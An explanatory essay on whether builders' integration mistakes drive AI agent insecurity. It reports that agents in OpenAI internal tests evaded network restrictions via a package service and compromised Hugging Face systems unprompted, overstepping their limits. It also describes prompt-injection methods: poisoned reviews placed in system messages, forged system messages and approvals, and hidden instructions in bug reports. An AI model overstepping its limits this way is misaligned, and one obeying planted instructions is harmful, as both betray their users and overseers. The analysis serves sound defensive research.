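# Are application builders' integration mistakes the main source of AI agent insecurity?

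## How an agent application is put together and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary functions that do things like search the web, read a mailbox or run commands on a computer. The conventional software around the model, called the harness, assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls it generates and stores its memory. Companies build customer service assistants, coding assistants and web browsers this way. Attackers have learned to turn these products against their users, often by inserting their own text into the model's input.

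Some people attribute most AI agent insecurity to application builders, who connect a model to users, data and tools in a particular product and, on this view, make the same few mistakes in those connections. Others attribute it to the model itself, and still others to the defaults of the software kits and protocols that builders use. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the connections are.

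### One request from start to finish

Imagine a shop with a support assistant on its website. A signed-in customer asks where an order has got to.

The harness starts by building a prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) describes this step for Codex, the company's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a message role that marks how much authority its text has. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. In the shop, the builder's standing instructions go in the system message and the customer's question goes in a user message. The harness also sends a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. OpenAI explains that its server then arranges these inputs into the form the model expects, so the builder does not write the final prompt word for word.

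The model cannot look anything up by itself, so it responds with a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract between application and model in which the model emits a structured request (here, to look up a particular order), and software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Most tools run in the builder's own code, though some run on Anthropic's servers. The builder has a good deal of control, since nothing happens to the shop's order database unless the builder's code does it.

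The harness then appends the call and its result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. In Codex, this inner loop repeats until the model produces a final message for the user (InfoQ, 2026). The label on a tool's result depends on the provider. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a separate tool role for outside data, which the model should use as information but never follow as instructions. In Anthropic's interface, the result goes in a labelled block inside a message whose role is user, as an example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows. A builder who moves between providers therefore cannot judge how trustworthy a text is by the name of its role.

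Last, the application sends the model's answer to another component. In the shop this is a web page; elsewhere it may be a database or a command shell. A component that acts on the text it receives is called a sink. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) places the model between the page the user sees and the services behind it, where the model picks tools, fills in their parameters and writes responses for display. According to the paper, the model carries an attacker's influence to a component that already trusts its input, and does not usually create a new low-level flaw.

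Many builders connect agents to tool servers through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), instead of writing each connection by hand. A host (the application containing the model) connects through a client to servers, each of which offers tools to call, data to read or prompt templates. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main SDKs, the code libraries builders use to implement the standard. MCP's rules require a host to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool. The protocol's designers concede that MCP cannot enforce such rules itself, so whoever writes the host must enforce them.

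### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its builder or user did not intend. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in something the model will read later, such as a web page, document, email or support ticket. Indirect injection is more worrying for agents because the user is the victim and the agent works with the user's access.

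Engineers have dealt with this mixture of commands and data before. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the handset. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text in a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. A parameterised query sends the command and the values separately, so the database treats the values only as data.

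A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It receives system instructions, questions, tool results and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. The labels that mark each role are part of the same stream. Model makers train their models to give some roles priority over others, but this only makes the models tend to follow that priority and doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may never come, and he prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

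An experiment by Ye and colleagues provides some evidence for this argument. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity alone. When text was written in the style of one role but marked as another, the classifier mostly chose the role that matched the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed models.

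### Who decides what

Whether an injected instruction does any harm depends on choices by four parties.

The model maker trains the model, including how strongly it prioritizes a system message over text on a web page. It usually also runs the interface that everyone else uses to access the model.

Framework and protocol makers write the reusable parts, and their design choices can decide a security question before the builder considers it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot built with LangChain, a popular framework. In this chatbot, LangChain prompts the model to complete a template, extracts the database query from the answer and runs it.

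The application builder decides which text goes into which role, which tools the model gets and with what access, and what happens to the output.

The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the finished product to use. Deployers may never see the code, yet they can widen an agent's reach considerably. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation. Employees then inherit access through their existing groups, and the connector works from their first login.

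One company can hold more than one of these positions. OpenAI trains models, runs the interface and builds Codex on top of it, and a small company may well build and deploy its own assistant.

### Three mistakes in one shop

Suppose the shop's builder wants the assistant to answer questions such as whether a jacket runs small, and so has the harness copy recent customer reviews into the system message, below the shop's own instructions. This is role misassignment, which means placing text from a less trusted source in a message role meant for a more trusted one. Anyone who can post a review can then write into the most authoritative part of the prompt, and the harness will load that text for every customer who asks about the jacket. The mistake makes a successful injection more likely and exposes more customers to it, but the injected text does no damage unless the model acts on it.

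The order tool only has to read the current customer's orders, but the builder connects it through a database account that can read, change and delete every record in the shop. The tool therefore has overbroad permissions, meaning more access than its task needs. The security literature usually calls this excessive agency, a term from a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, where high-impact actions go ahead without anyone's approval. Two of its examples closely resemble the shop. In one, a tool that only needs to read data connects with an identity that can also update, insert and delete it. In the other, a tool that serves a single user works through a privileged account that can access every user's files.

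The full-access account increases the possible damage, because a hijacked assistant could now reveal other customers' addresses or empty the order table. This could also happen without an attacker, since OWASP lists a model's own errors among the triggers. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to app builders, recommends that a tool act with the user's own permissions and that the service behind it check each request again, whatever the model decided.

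The web page, finally, inserts the assistant's replies as raw HTML, the markup language that browsers turn into pages. If a reply contains a script, the customer's browser runs it as though the shop had written it, inside the customer's logged-in session. Web developers have long known this problem as cross-site scripting. The standard protection is output encoding, which converts the characters that HTML treats as markup so that the browser displays them as text. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises builders to treat the model like any other user and to match the encoding to the destination. Without encoding, damage can also occur in the customer's browser, where the database account's permissions have no effect.

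| The builder repairs only this | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Reviews move from the system message to a block marked as outside data | Plant an instruction that the model may still follow, though it now lacks the system message's authority; inject directly through the chat; exploit the full-access account and the raw HTML as before |
| The order tool gets a read-only account limited to the signed-in customer | Steer replies through a review; run a script in the customer's browser and take what that session can see, including the customer's own orders |
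| The page encodes every reply | Reach any order record through the tool, before a reply exists to encode; mislead customers in plain text |

The restricted account and the encoding step work no matter what the model does, but moving the reviews helps only as far as the model respects the new label. David C therefore tells designers to put more weight on deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Even with all three repairs, the shop's assistant could repeat a planted falsehood about the returns policy, and neither database permissions nor encoding would catch it.

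The mistakes also overlap. If the order tool accepts an order number, a parameterised query keeps that number from altering the command. If the model writes the entire query, the tool becomes a sink for model output, and there is no fixed command to protect. Running such a query unchecked through a full-access account is both an output-handling mistake and a permissions mistake. A serious incident at this shop might have three causes on the builder's side and one in the model, and the statistics would depend on which of them an analyst recorded.

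### Two ways of labelling the same flaw

Analysts mostly describe these weaknesses in one of two vocabularies. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Cross-site scripting, for example, is CWE-79, and SQL injection is CWE-89. In November 2024, MITRE added *CWE-1427*, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. MITRE classifies it as a special case of command injection.

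That definition seems to point to the builder, who constructs the prompt, but the rest of the entry is less clear about who is responsible. MITRE lists design, implementation, configuration and integration among the stages where the weakness can be introduced. Under implementation it includes training that doesn't account for malicious input, which is the model maker's work. It also advises analysts that a different CWE number may fit when a prompt draws on third-party sources that should not have been trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. The shop's poisoned review might therefore be filed under another number, and a count of vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1427 may well understate how common prompt injection is.

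The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 describes risks to a whole system, including prompt injection (LLM01), improper output handling (LLM05) and excessive agency (LLM06). The other seven categories are leaks of confidential data, compromised components from suppliers, tampering with training data or models, exposure of the system prompt, flaws in the indexed stores from which many applications retrieve text, misinformation, and runaway use that exhausts computing resources or money. Missing output encoding clearly falls under LLM05, and overbroad permissions under LLM06. Role misassignment falls under LLM01, which also covers injections that worked even though the builder had labelled each text correctly. An LLM01 label alone is therefore not evidence that either the builder or the model is to blame.

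Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, use both CWE, which describes how the code fails, and OWASP, which describes how the system came to be exposed, because neither scheme covers both. One of their examples is a published advisory about a language-model package in which an attacker could run arbitrary code. The advisory correctly carries the CWE number for code injection, but that number doesn't show that the attack went through prompt templates and model-generated text.

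OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August 2026 and, for the first time, tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to last. The ranks are judgements about priorities, not measured shares of the harm. The risk codes changed with the order, so a code such as LLM05 in Shifat and colleagues refers to the 2025 list.

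## Three views of where the fault lies

Neither CWE nor OWASP settles who is at fault when an agent causes harm, so security people argue about it. In November 2025, two friends in the field debated it publicly. Thacker (2025) argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that prompt injection is almost never the root cause of a flaw. A day later, Miessler (2025) replied in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that it is a vulnerability in its own right. They agreed on how the attacks work but disagreed on which part of the system to call broken, which is also true of much of the wider dispute.

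### The case against builders

Thacker, who reports security flaws to companies for rewards, imagines an assistant that reads a user's email. Anyone can send the user a message, so an attacker can always get text in front of the model. The data might then leak through an image that the application loads automatically, an email that the agent sends or a web request that it makes. The injection is much the same each time, but each leak needs a different fix: limiting where images can come from, asking the user before sending mail, or stopping the agent from visiting addresses that the model composed. Thacker complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. He estimates, from his impression as a practitioner rather than a count, that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do.

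Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian make the argument more systematically, showing how an attacker's text could reach each of eight classic web flaws through a model. In one documented case, a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. Order numbers were predictable, and the lookup service behind the chatbot never checked whether the person asking owned the order. An ordinary web form connected to that service would have leaked the same data, and an ownership check would have protected both. If most cases are like this one, ordinary secure engineering would remove most of the harm.

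But their choice of cases favours that conclusion. They set out to study traditional web flaws and excluded attacks that inject program code through the model, so every example was bound to end in such a flaw. Three of the eight are scenarios they constructed by analogy. They concede that an attack's success depends partly on the model, since the seven they tested differed considerably.

Some framework maintainers hold a practical version of this view. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, by Shen, Dai and colleagues, collects maintainers' replies to reports that attackers could steer a model's output into a dangerous tool. One report was about LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, and its feature for turning a user's question into a database query. The maintainer answered that such features will always have exploits, and that developers who build on them must understand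 the risks and use them safely. A maintainer of Langflow, a tool for assembling agents, said it was the administrator's responsibility not to let clients run code, and thought that even a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) would not keep determined attackers out.

The reply from MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, was only that security and functionality always trade off. This assigns no responsibility, but it helps explain the other two replies. A product that has to test arbitrary programs must be able to run them. LangChain's maintainers had the same problem with a module that ran code written by the model. They blocked dangerous functions, researchers got around the blocks, and after several rounds the maintainers moved the module into a package labelled experimental. Shen and colleagues describe this kind of move as developers explicitly declining responsibility for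 the code's security.

Responsibility can be passed down until it reaches someone who can't exercise it. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on IBM Research's attempts to break into two proprietary agent products in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. One product proposed fixes for software bugs whenever a developer tagged a bug report. Its team told the testers that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in a report that the model would read and the developer couldn't see on screen.

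User approval, which is also among Thacker's repairs, has a second weakness in that people tire of reading the requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve individual actions. A single coding task can produce dozens of these requests. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that agent security is chiefly a problem of how people and agents interact, a position outside the three views.

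The best support for blaming the software around the model comes from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere. It proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an unknown program, and putting the controls outside it. The researchers examined eleven real attacks. All of them broke the security principle that sensitive information should not flow to untrusted places, and at least six involved an agent with more privilege than it needed. In one of the eleven, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted one that could leak secret keys.

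The group believe these principles could have prevented the attacks, but they don't claim that builders can simply apply them. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. But a user can ask an agent for almost anything, and the right permissions may change halfway through the task. Translating a loosely worded request into exact permissions is still a research problem, and so is tracking which data influenced a model's output. A general-purpose assistant depends on solving these problems, but the shop's order lookup needs only ordinary engineering.

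A capable agent may also find gaps that its builder missed. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents running with some model safeguards disabled used a shared package service to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The group attributes this to incomplete controls, because the package service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That may be right, but expecting builders to close such gaps sets a high standard for "ordinary" engineering.

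Thacker admits one kind of exception. Suppose an agent reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker writes text into the logs that makes it ignore a real threat. The builder has no excess permission to remove and no output to encode, because the harm is the agent's wrong judgement. For such cases, Thacker advises improving the prompt, the filters and the model's training, and accepting the remaining risk.

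### The case against the model

Miessler thinks the exception is closer to the general case. Security people call SQL injection a vulnerability, not just a way to deliver an attack, and Miessler sees the same confusion of instructions and data in a model. Miessler compares the risk to a pope walking through crowds, which the job requires but which is still a weakness his guards have to plan for. Miessler fears that engineers who dismiss the confusion as background will stop looking for designs that avoid it.

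The comparison with SQL injection partly supports those who blame the model. Builders can fix SQL injection themselves with parameterised queries, but Miessler acknowledges that human language offers nothing equivalent. The case for blaming the model rests on this gap, since even a careful builder of agents remains exposed. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made the same point at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

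*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this view. It examines chatbot plugins, the ready-made components that website owners install to get an assistant. In its experiments, attacks using planted text still succeeded in roughly 5–10% of attempts, even with that text in the tool role and a stronger system prompt.

People who accept this diagnosis draw opposite conclusions about training. Some conclude that hardening the model does the most good, because one model serves many applications. The 17 plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study run on more than 10,000 websites and send their conversations to commercial models. Few of the small businesses that run those sites will audit a prompt, but all of them could gain from a model that resists injection better. Hardening also helps in cases like Thacker's log reader, where outside controls have little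 to restrict. Even the group who want controls outside the model describe robustness as the dominant approach in the field. They accept that defences in the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful.

That leverage depends on builders, because training a model to respect message roles helps only when messages are labelled correctly. Kaya and colleagues point out that if a plugin lets an attacker's text arrive labelled as a system message, the model faces a situation its training did not cover, and its training to prioritise system messages now helps the attacker. A hardened model may therefore offer the least protection to the careless builders who most need it.

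The opposite view is that training cannot remove the flaw. David C doubts that a complete fix will ever come. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always succeed. Its evidence is that attackers repeatedly defeated the defences researchers built into image-recognition models, and that the pattern has continued with language models.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a different argument, which would apply even to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Someone might ask for a travel refund by email and mention that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that disregards everything in emails will also disregard genuine approvals.

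Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, based on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what authority it moves. They extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker can then succeed with one false claim that would make the action proper if it were true, such as a forged message in which the user had already agreed to it. An automated attacker using such forgeries got an email assistant to send unauthorised mail in 96.7% of scenarios.

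Their impossibility argument starts with two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker forged it. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1 regardless of how the model was trained, so a more cautious agent carries out fewer attacks only by refusing more honest requests.

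The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that such a pair of situations always exists, because this depends on what the agent can verify. A digitally signed approval or a question to the user would often let the agent tell the two apart. The argument also isn't specific to language models, since a human clerk with only the email would face the same choice. Builders can act on it, because they decide which records the agent can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend training models to judge context and adding a separate layer of software that verifies claims.

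### The case against the defaults

Thousands of builders who make the same mistake may have got it from the same source. Eight of the plugins Kaya and colleagues studied, running on about 8,000 websites, accepted a conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it, so an attacker could insert a forged system message. The site owners had not written that code and probably didn't know about it.

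The researchers reported the flaw to the plugin makers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most widely used plugin had moved the history to the server, a single change that could protect every site using it. Another maker only added a logged warning, replying that some customers' workflows depend on altering messages.

Plugin makers supply shop owners with defaults, but from the model company's point of view they are application builders who misused message roles. The 8,000 websites can therefore count as evidence for either view, depending on whom one calls the builder.

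A framework's design can contribute to leaks from agent "skills", add-on packages that equip an agent for particular tasks. Programmers often print values to the screen while testing, which does little harm on their own machines. Agent frameworks, however, capture what a skill prints and insert it into the model's context, so a printed password becomes part of the conversation. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), this kind of exposure accounts for 80.5% of the vulnerable skills. The paper recommends that frameworks remove recognisable credentials before the text reaches the model, but it also advises skill developers to scan for secrets before publishing. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, from the security company OX Security, is blunter about MCP. It attributes a way of running commands on servers to a design decision in the protocol rather than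 a coding error.

Eykholt and colleagues came to blame defaults after testing two products built by professional teams. Both products came from organisations with stricter reviews than open-source projects usually have, but they still had familiar weaknesses. The second was a platform on which customers could build agents. Its designers placed few restrictions on running code because they assumed customers would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Eykholt and colleagues now want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that builders can switch on with a simple call, rather than just demand secure development. Two products are a small sample, and the team did not test whether builders would use such sandboxes.

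They also reviewed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. It has many protections, but its main session runs outside the sandbox by default, and its permission rules cover so many overlapping levels that users can easily misconfigure them. Protections are much weaker when users have to find them and set them up correctly than when they are already on.

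This view has some historical support. David C recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. Framework makers could do the same for two of the mistakes in the shop by encoding output automatically and giving new tools read-only access. Role misassignment would be harder to fix. A framework can put retrieved text in the right role by default, but the model may still follow instructions in that text, whereas a parameterised query prevents the database from running input as SQL.

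### What "main source" can mean

In the shop example, an attacker plants an instruction in a review, the harness copies the review into the system message, the model follows the instruction, and the order tool deletes records through a full-access account whose settings the builder copied from the framework's sample code. Which of these was the main source of the damage?

If the "main source" means the place with the most flaws, the answer depends on how flaws are counted. The unchecked conversation history could count as eight flaws, one for each plugin, or about 8,000, one for each website. A model's general tendency to follow planted text could count once, thousands of times, or not at all.

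One might instead mean a necessary cause, without which the harm would not have happened. The model's obedience was necessary, but so was the full-access account, because the model could not have deleted anything with read-only access. The sample code was also necessary if the builder would have chosen a narrower account without it. An accident can have several necessary causes, so finding one does not rule out others. Miessler largely uses this sense in arguing that the model's confusion contributes to the risk, whether or not anyone can remove that confusion.

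A third meaning is the place where the problem is easiest to fix. Thacker's "root cause" is close to this, since Thacker wants developers to fix what they can fix. The LlamaIndex maintainer can also appeal to it, because only the integrator knows what a particular database contains and who should read it. But which fix is easiest depends on who has to do the work. One builder can narrow one account's permissions with very little effort, though getting thousands of builders to do so may take a great deal. A framework maker can change a default once, at the risk of breaking applications that rely on the old behaviour.

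Someone could therefore believe, without contradiction, that most flaws are in builders' code, that most injection attacks need a model that can be fooled, and that changing a framework's defaults is the easiest repair. People who hold the three views often defend one of these claims against people asserting another. They do disagree, however, on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Where do the recorded flaws lie? People who blame builders expect to find most of them in the code that connects a model to tools and data, where known repairs would work. If the defaults are to blame, the same flaw should recur across applications that share a framework. Many attacks on correctly built agents would point to the model.

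2. Would a better model make the builders' mistakes harmless? A model that almost never followed planted instructions would make the misplaced review much less dangerous. It would not help with the chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses, where the service behind it would answer anyone who supplied an order number. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would add that no amount of training lets a model recognise a forged approval that it has no means of checking.

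3. Can builders be expected to avoid the mistakes? Kaya and colleagues doubt that plugin developers will adopt stronger defences, given the engineering work and the extra cost of using the models. If they are right, builders could be responsible for most of the flaws and still be the wrong people to rely on for preventing them.

4. Which change would have stopped the harm that actually occurred? Laboratory attacks establish what is possible, but they don't show how often it happens or what it costs anyone. A fairer test takes real incidents and asks of each whether a hardened model, a safer default or a more careful builder would have prevented the damage. More than one of them may have been enough, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

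## What vulnerability records say about the source

Software projects publish many of their security flaws, so counting can partly settle whether most recorded flaws lie in the code around the model. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each disclosed flaw its own number, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue numbers kinds of weakness. GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code, publishes advisories that name the affected package, rate the severity and usually give a CWE number. Several research teams have sorted these records for software that uses language models. Their counts mostly support blaming that software rather than the model, but they provide much less evidence about application builders in particular.

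### Mostly familiar flaws

Shen and colleagues presented the most relevant count in November 2025. They searched GitHub for agent projects, added projects from two curated lists, dropped any with fewer than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and studied the 50 most popular of the remaining 123. They collected flaws from the CVE list and the projects' own advisories, and also from ordinary bug reports because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing it. They traced each of the resulting 221 flaws to a part of the application.

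The user interface had the most vulnerabilities, with 95, and they were the kinds found in any web application. In 34 cases the software let people gain privileges without proper checks, in 33 it let outsiders choose which files or other resources it opened, and the other 28 were assorted web flaws.

Tools came next, with 68 flaws. In 52 of these, the application passed the model's output to a tool without filtering it. In another 15, it did the same with the user's text, so an attacker didn't need the model. The last was a cryptographic key written into the code. The display of results had 29 flaws. Of these, 25 let an attacker run a script in the browser without using the model, and only 3 involved a script that the model had written. The remaining flaws were in document retrieval (12), the code that parses the model's answers (7), prompt management (5) and the model component (3), plus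 2 outside the application.

No root cause in this scheme is a model following instructions in text it should have ignored. Even the three flaws in the model component involve untrusted configuration files and an unhandled error.

Shen and colleagues call 82 of the flaws (37.1%) agent-specific because exploiting them must involve prompts, the model or retrieval. That number equals the total of the 52 tool flaws, the 3 model-written scripts and everything under retrieval, parsing, prompts and the model component. Some of these flaws would exist even if the model behaved perfectly. For example, one retrieval component in LlamaIndex pasted the user's search text into a database command, which is an ordinary SQL injection flaw.

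In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test by asking whether an attack needs the model to act at all. They collected 2,888 records for 230 open-source components, and five researchers reconstructed how each attack would work. Only 41 needed the model. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated, and in 7 it ran generated database queries. Another 7 depended on the model choosing a tool or filling in the tool's inputs, 4 on unsafe display of the model's output, and 3 on faulty parsing. Even in these 41, the recorded flaw is in what other software does with the model's output.

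In an earlier count, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 529 flaws reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024, and placed 50.3% of them in the "application layer". This is only indirect evidence for blaming builders, because the layer includes orchestration frameworks such as LangChain, gateways to models, retrieval software and plugins as well as finished applications. Applications and front ends account for 210 of the layer's 266 flaws.

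The "model layer", which accounts for 42.7% of the flaws, is just as easy to misread because it consists of the software that people use to train, serve and monitor models. Of its 226 flaws, 124 are in logging and operations tools. The category mostly contains bugs in dashboards and training libraries, so it is weak evidence that models themselves are insecure. The researchers classified only 28 of all 529 flaws as failures to validate model output, though others may fall under broader labels such as code injection.

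| Count | What the researchers sampled | Flaws | Flaws that involve the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 50 popular agent projects | 221 | 82 (37.1%), including flaws in prompts and retrieval |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 75 projects, from training tools to front ends | 529 | 28 (5.3%), filed as unvalidated model output |
| Ma and colleagues | 230 components | 2,888 | 41 (1.4%), where the attack needs the model |

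The shares differ this much mainly because the samples and definitions differ. A library that loads model files can have serious flaws that an attacker can exploit before the model produces any output. The more such software a sample contains, the smaller the model's share looks. The sample of agent projects is the most relevant to a question about agents, and the model's share there is over a third.

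Shifat and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the kinds of flaw. They searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models, and found no new class of code weakness in the 295 they gathered. Programmers knew about the three most common weaknesses long before language models could run shell commands. Code injection ranked first, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data and may run an attacker's code.

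### How much the three mistakes explain

A missing login check is a mistake in the software around the model, but it isn't role misassignment, an overbroad permission or unchecked model output. Ordinary bugs like this, even many of them, aren't enough to show that builders make a few characteristic integration mistakes.

In Shen and colleagues' data, unchecked model output accounts for 62 flaws, or 28% of the total, counting the 52 tool flaws, the 7 parsing flaws and the 3 involving model-written scripts. Passing model output to a tool is the most common single root cause they found.

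Role misassignment rarely appears among the 221 flaws. Three involve unsafe user input in a prompt template, and two involve loading untrusted prompt files. Even these five may not all be cases of a wrong role, since a template can put user input in a user message and still be unsafe. The classification scheme has no category for overbroad permissions. If someone had reported the shop's order tool, an analyst using this scheme would probably have recorded the unfiltered input rather than the full-access account that let the attacker empty the table.

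About 70% of the flaws do not resemble any of the three mistakes. Some may still involve excessive access, which the scheme cannot identify, but most look like conventional failures of access control, file handling and web security.

The OWASP categories do cover permissions. Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories about packages built for language models or commonly used with them. Two people labelled each advisory independently, then resolved their disagreements. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 had more than one, so the percentages add up to well over 100.

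Supply chain was the most frequent label, at 44%, followed by excessive agency (20%), prompt injection (18%), and leaks of sensitive information and runaway resource use (17% each). Improper output handling was at 12%, well below the 28% for unchecked output among the agent projects. The difference is partly due to the sample, which included software for running models, where nothing acts on the output.

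The overlaps between labels are more informative than the totals. Of the 12 advisories labeled with improper output handling, 10 were also labeled with prompt injection. The published overlaps imply that 29 of the 100 advisories had one or more of the labels for prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. They also imply that 13 of the 18 prompt-injection advisories had at least one of the other two labels. In those 13, the annotators saw a fault in how the software handled the model's output or in how much it let the model do.

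This fits Thacker's argument that injection is usually the route to some other flaw, though 13 of 18 (72%) is below his estimate of 95%. The sample of advisories is also very small, and its source has reasons to favour his conclusion.

### Repairs that do not hold

If the flaws are ordinary, ordinary engineering should remove them. Developers in the 50 agent projects fixed or mitigated 133 of the 221 flaws (60.2%) within 60 days and dealt with another 26 later. The median time was 11 days. Shen and colleagues chose the 60-day cut-off based on their own experience. Developers ignored or disputed 52 reports, and acknowledged the risk in 10 others without acting on it.

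Shen and colleagues then checked whether the 159 attempted repairs worked. In 104 cases attackers could no longer exploit the flaw, and in 12 they could do so only if the user had configured the product badly. If both groups count as successes, 73.0% of the repairs worked. The other 43 flaws were still exploitable, and nobody had tried to fix another 62, so 105 flaws, or 47.5% of the total, had no proper remedy.

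Of the 43 failed repairs, 24 were for flaws where the application passed model output to a tool. There were only 52 such flaws, so repairs failed for nearly half of them, compared with 19 of the other 169. Developers seem reasonably good at repairing the mistakes web programmers have always made, but much worse at repairing this one, which is characteristic of agents.

In 17 of the 43 failures, the developers only posted a warning or moved the risky feature into a package labelled experimental, as LangChain's maintainers did. In 24 failures, they added filters that attackers could get around. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the trade-off between security and functionality, since a filter strict enough to be secure would also block much of what people want the agent to do.

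Wang, Zhao and colleagues found a far lower failure rate in their broader collection, where 24 of 300 available fixes (8%) did not work and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. They looked at code patches, whereas Shen and colleagues also counted warnings as attempted repairs, which probably explains part of the gap.

Builders' code may contain most of the recorded flaws, but the repair data weaken the case for simply blaming builders. The maintainers of some very popular projects tried to fix the flaw most closely tied to agents and often failed. A small company that connects a model to its order database is unlikely to do better by writing its own filter.

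### What never gets an advisory

An agent might follow an instruction planted in an email and forward a confidential file, using a mail tool that its user meant it to have. The file would be leaked even though the code worked as its developer intended. There may be no patch to release, so a vulnerability database may have nothing to record.

Some people who influence these databases think this is how it should be. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that problems such as adversarial prompts and poisoned training data resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the list, a working group drafting guidance on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number emphasized that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. That may be true, but if the guidance follows from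 this belief, later CVE counts will tend to confirm it.

OpenClaw, the assistant that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed, shows how a reporting policy can affect the figures. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 of the project's advisories by component. More than half concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts (121) or the links to messaging platforms (119). The text that the model reads accounted for 11 advisories (2.3%), and the interface to the model provider for 2 (0.4%).

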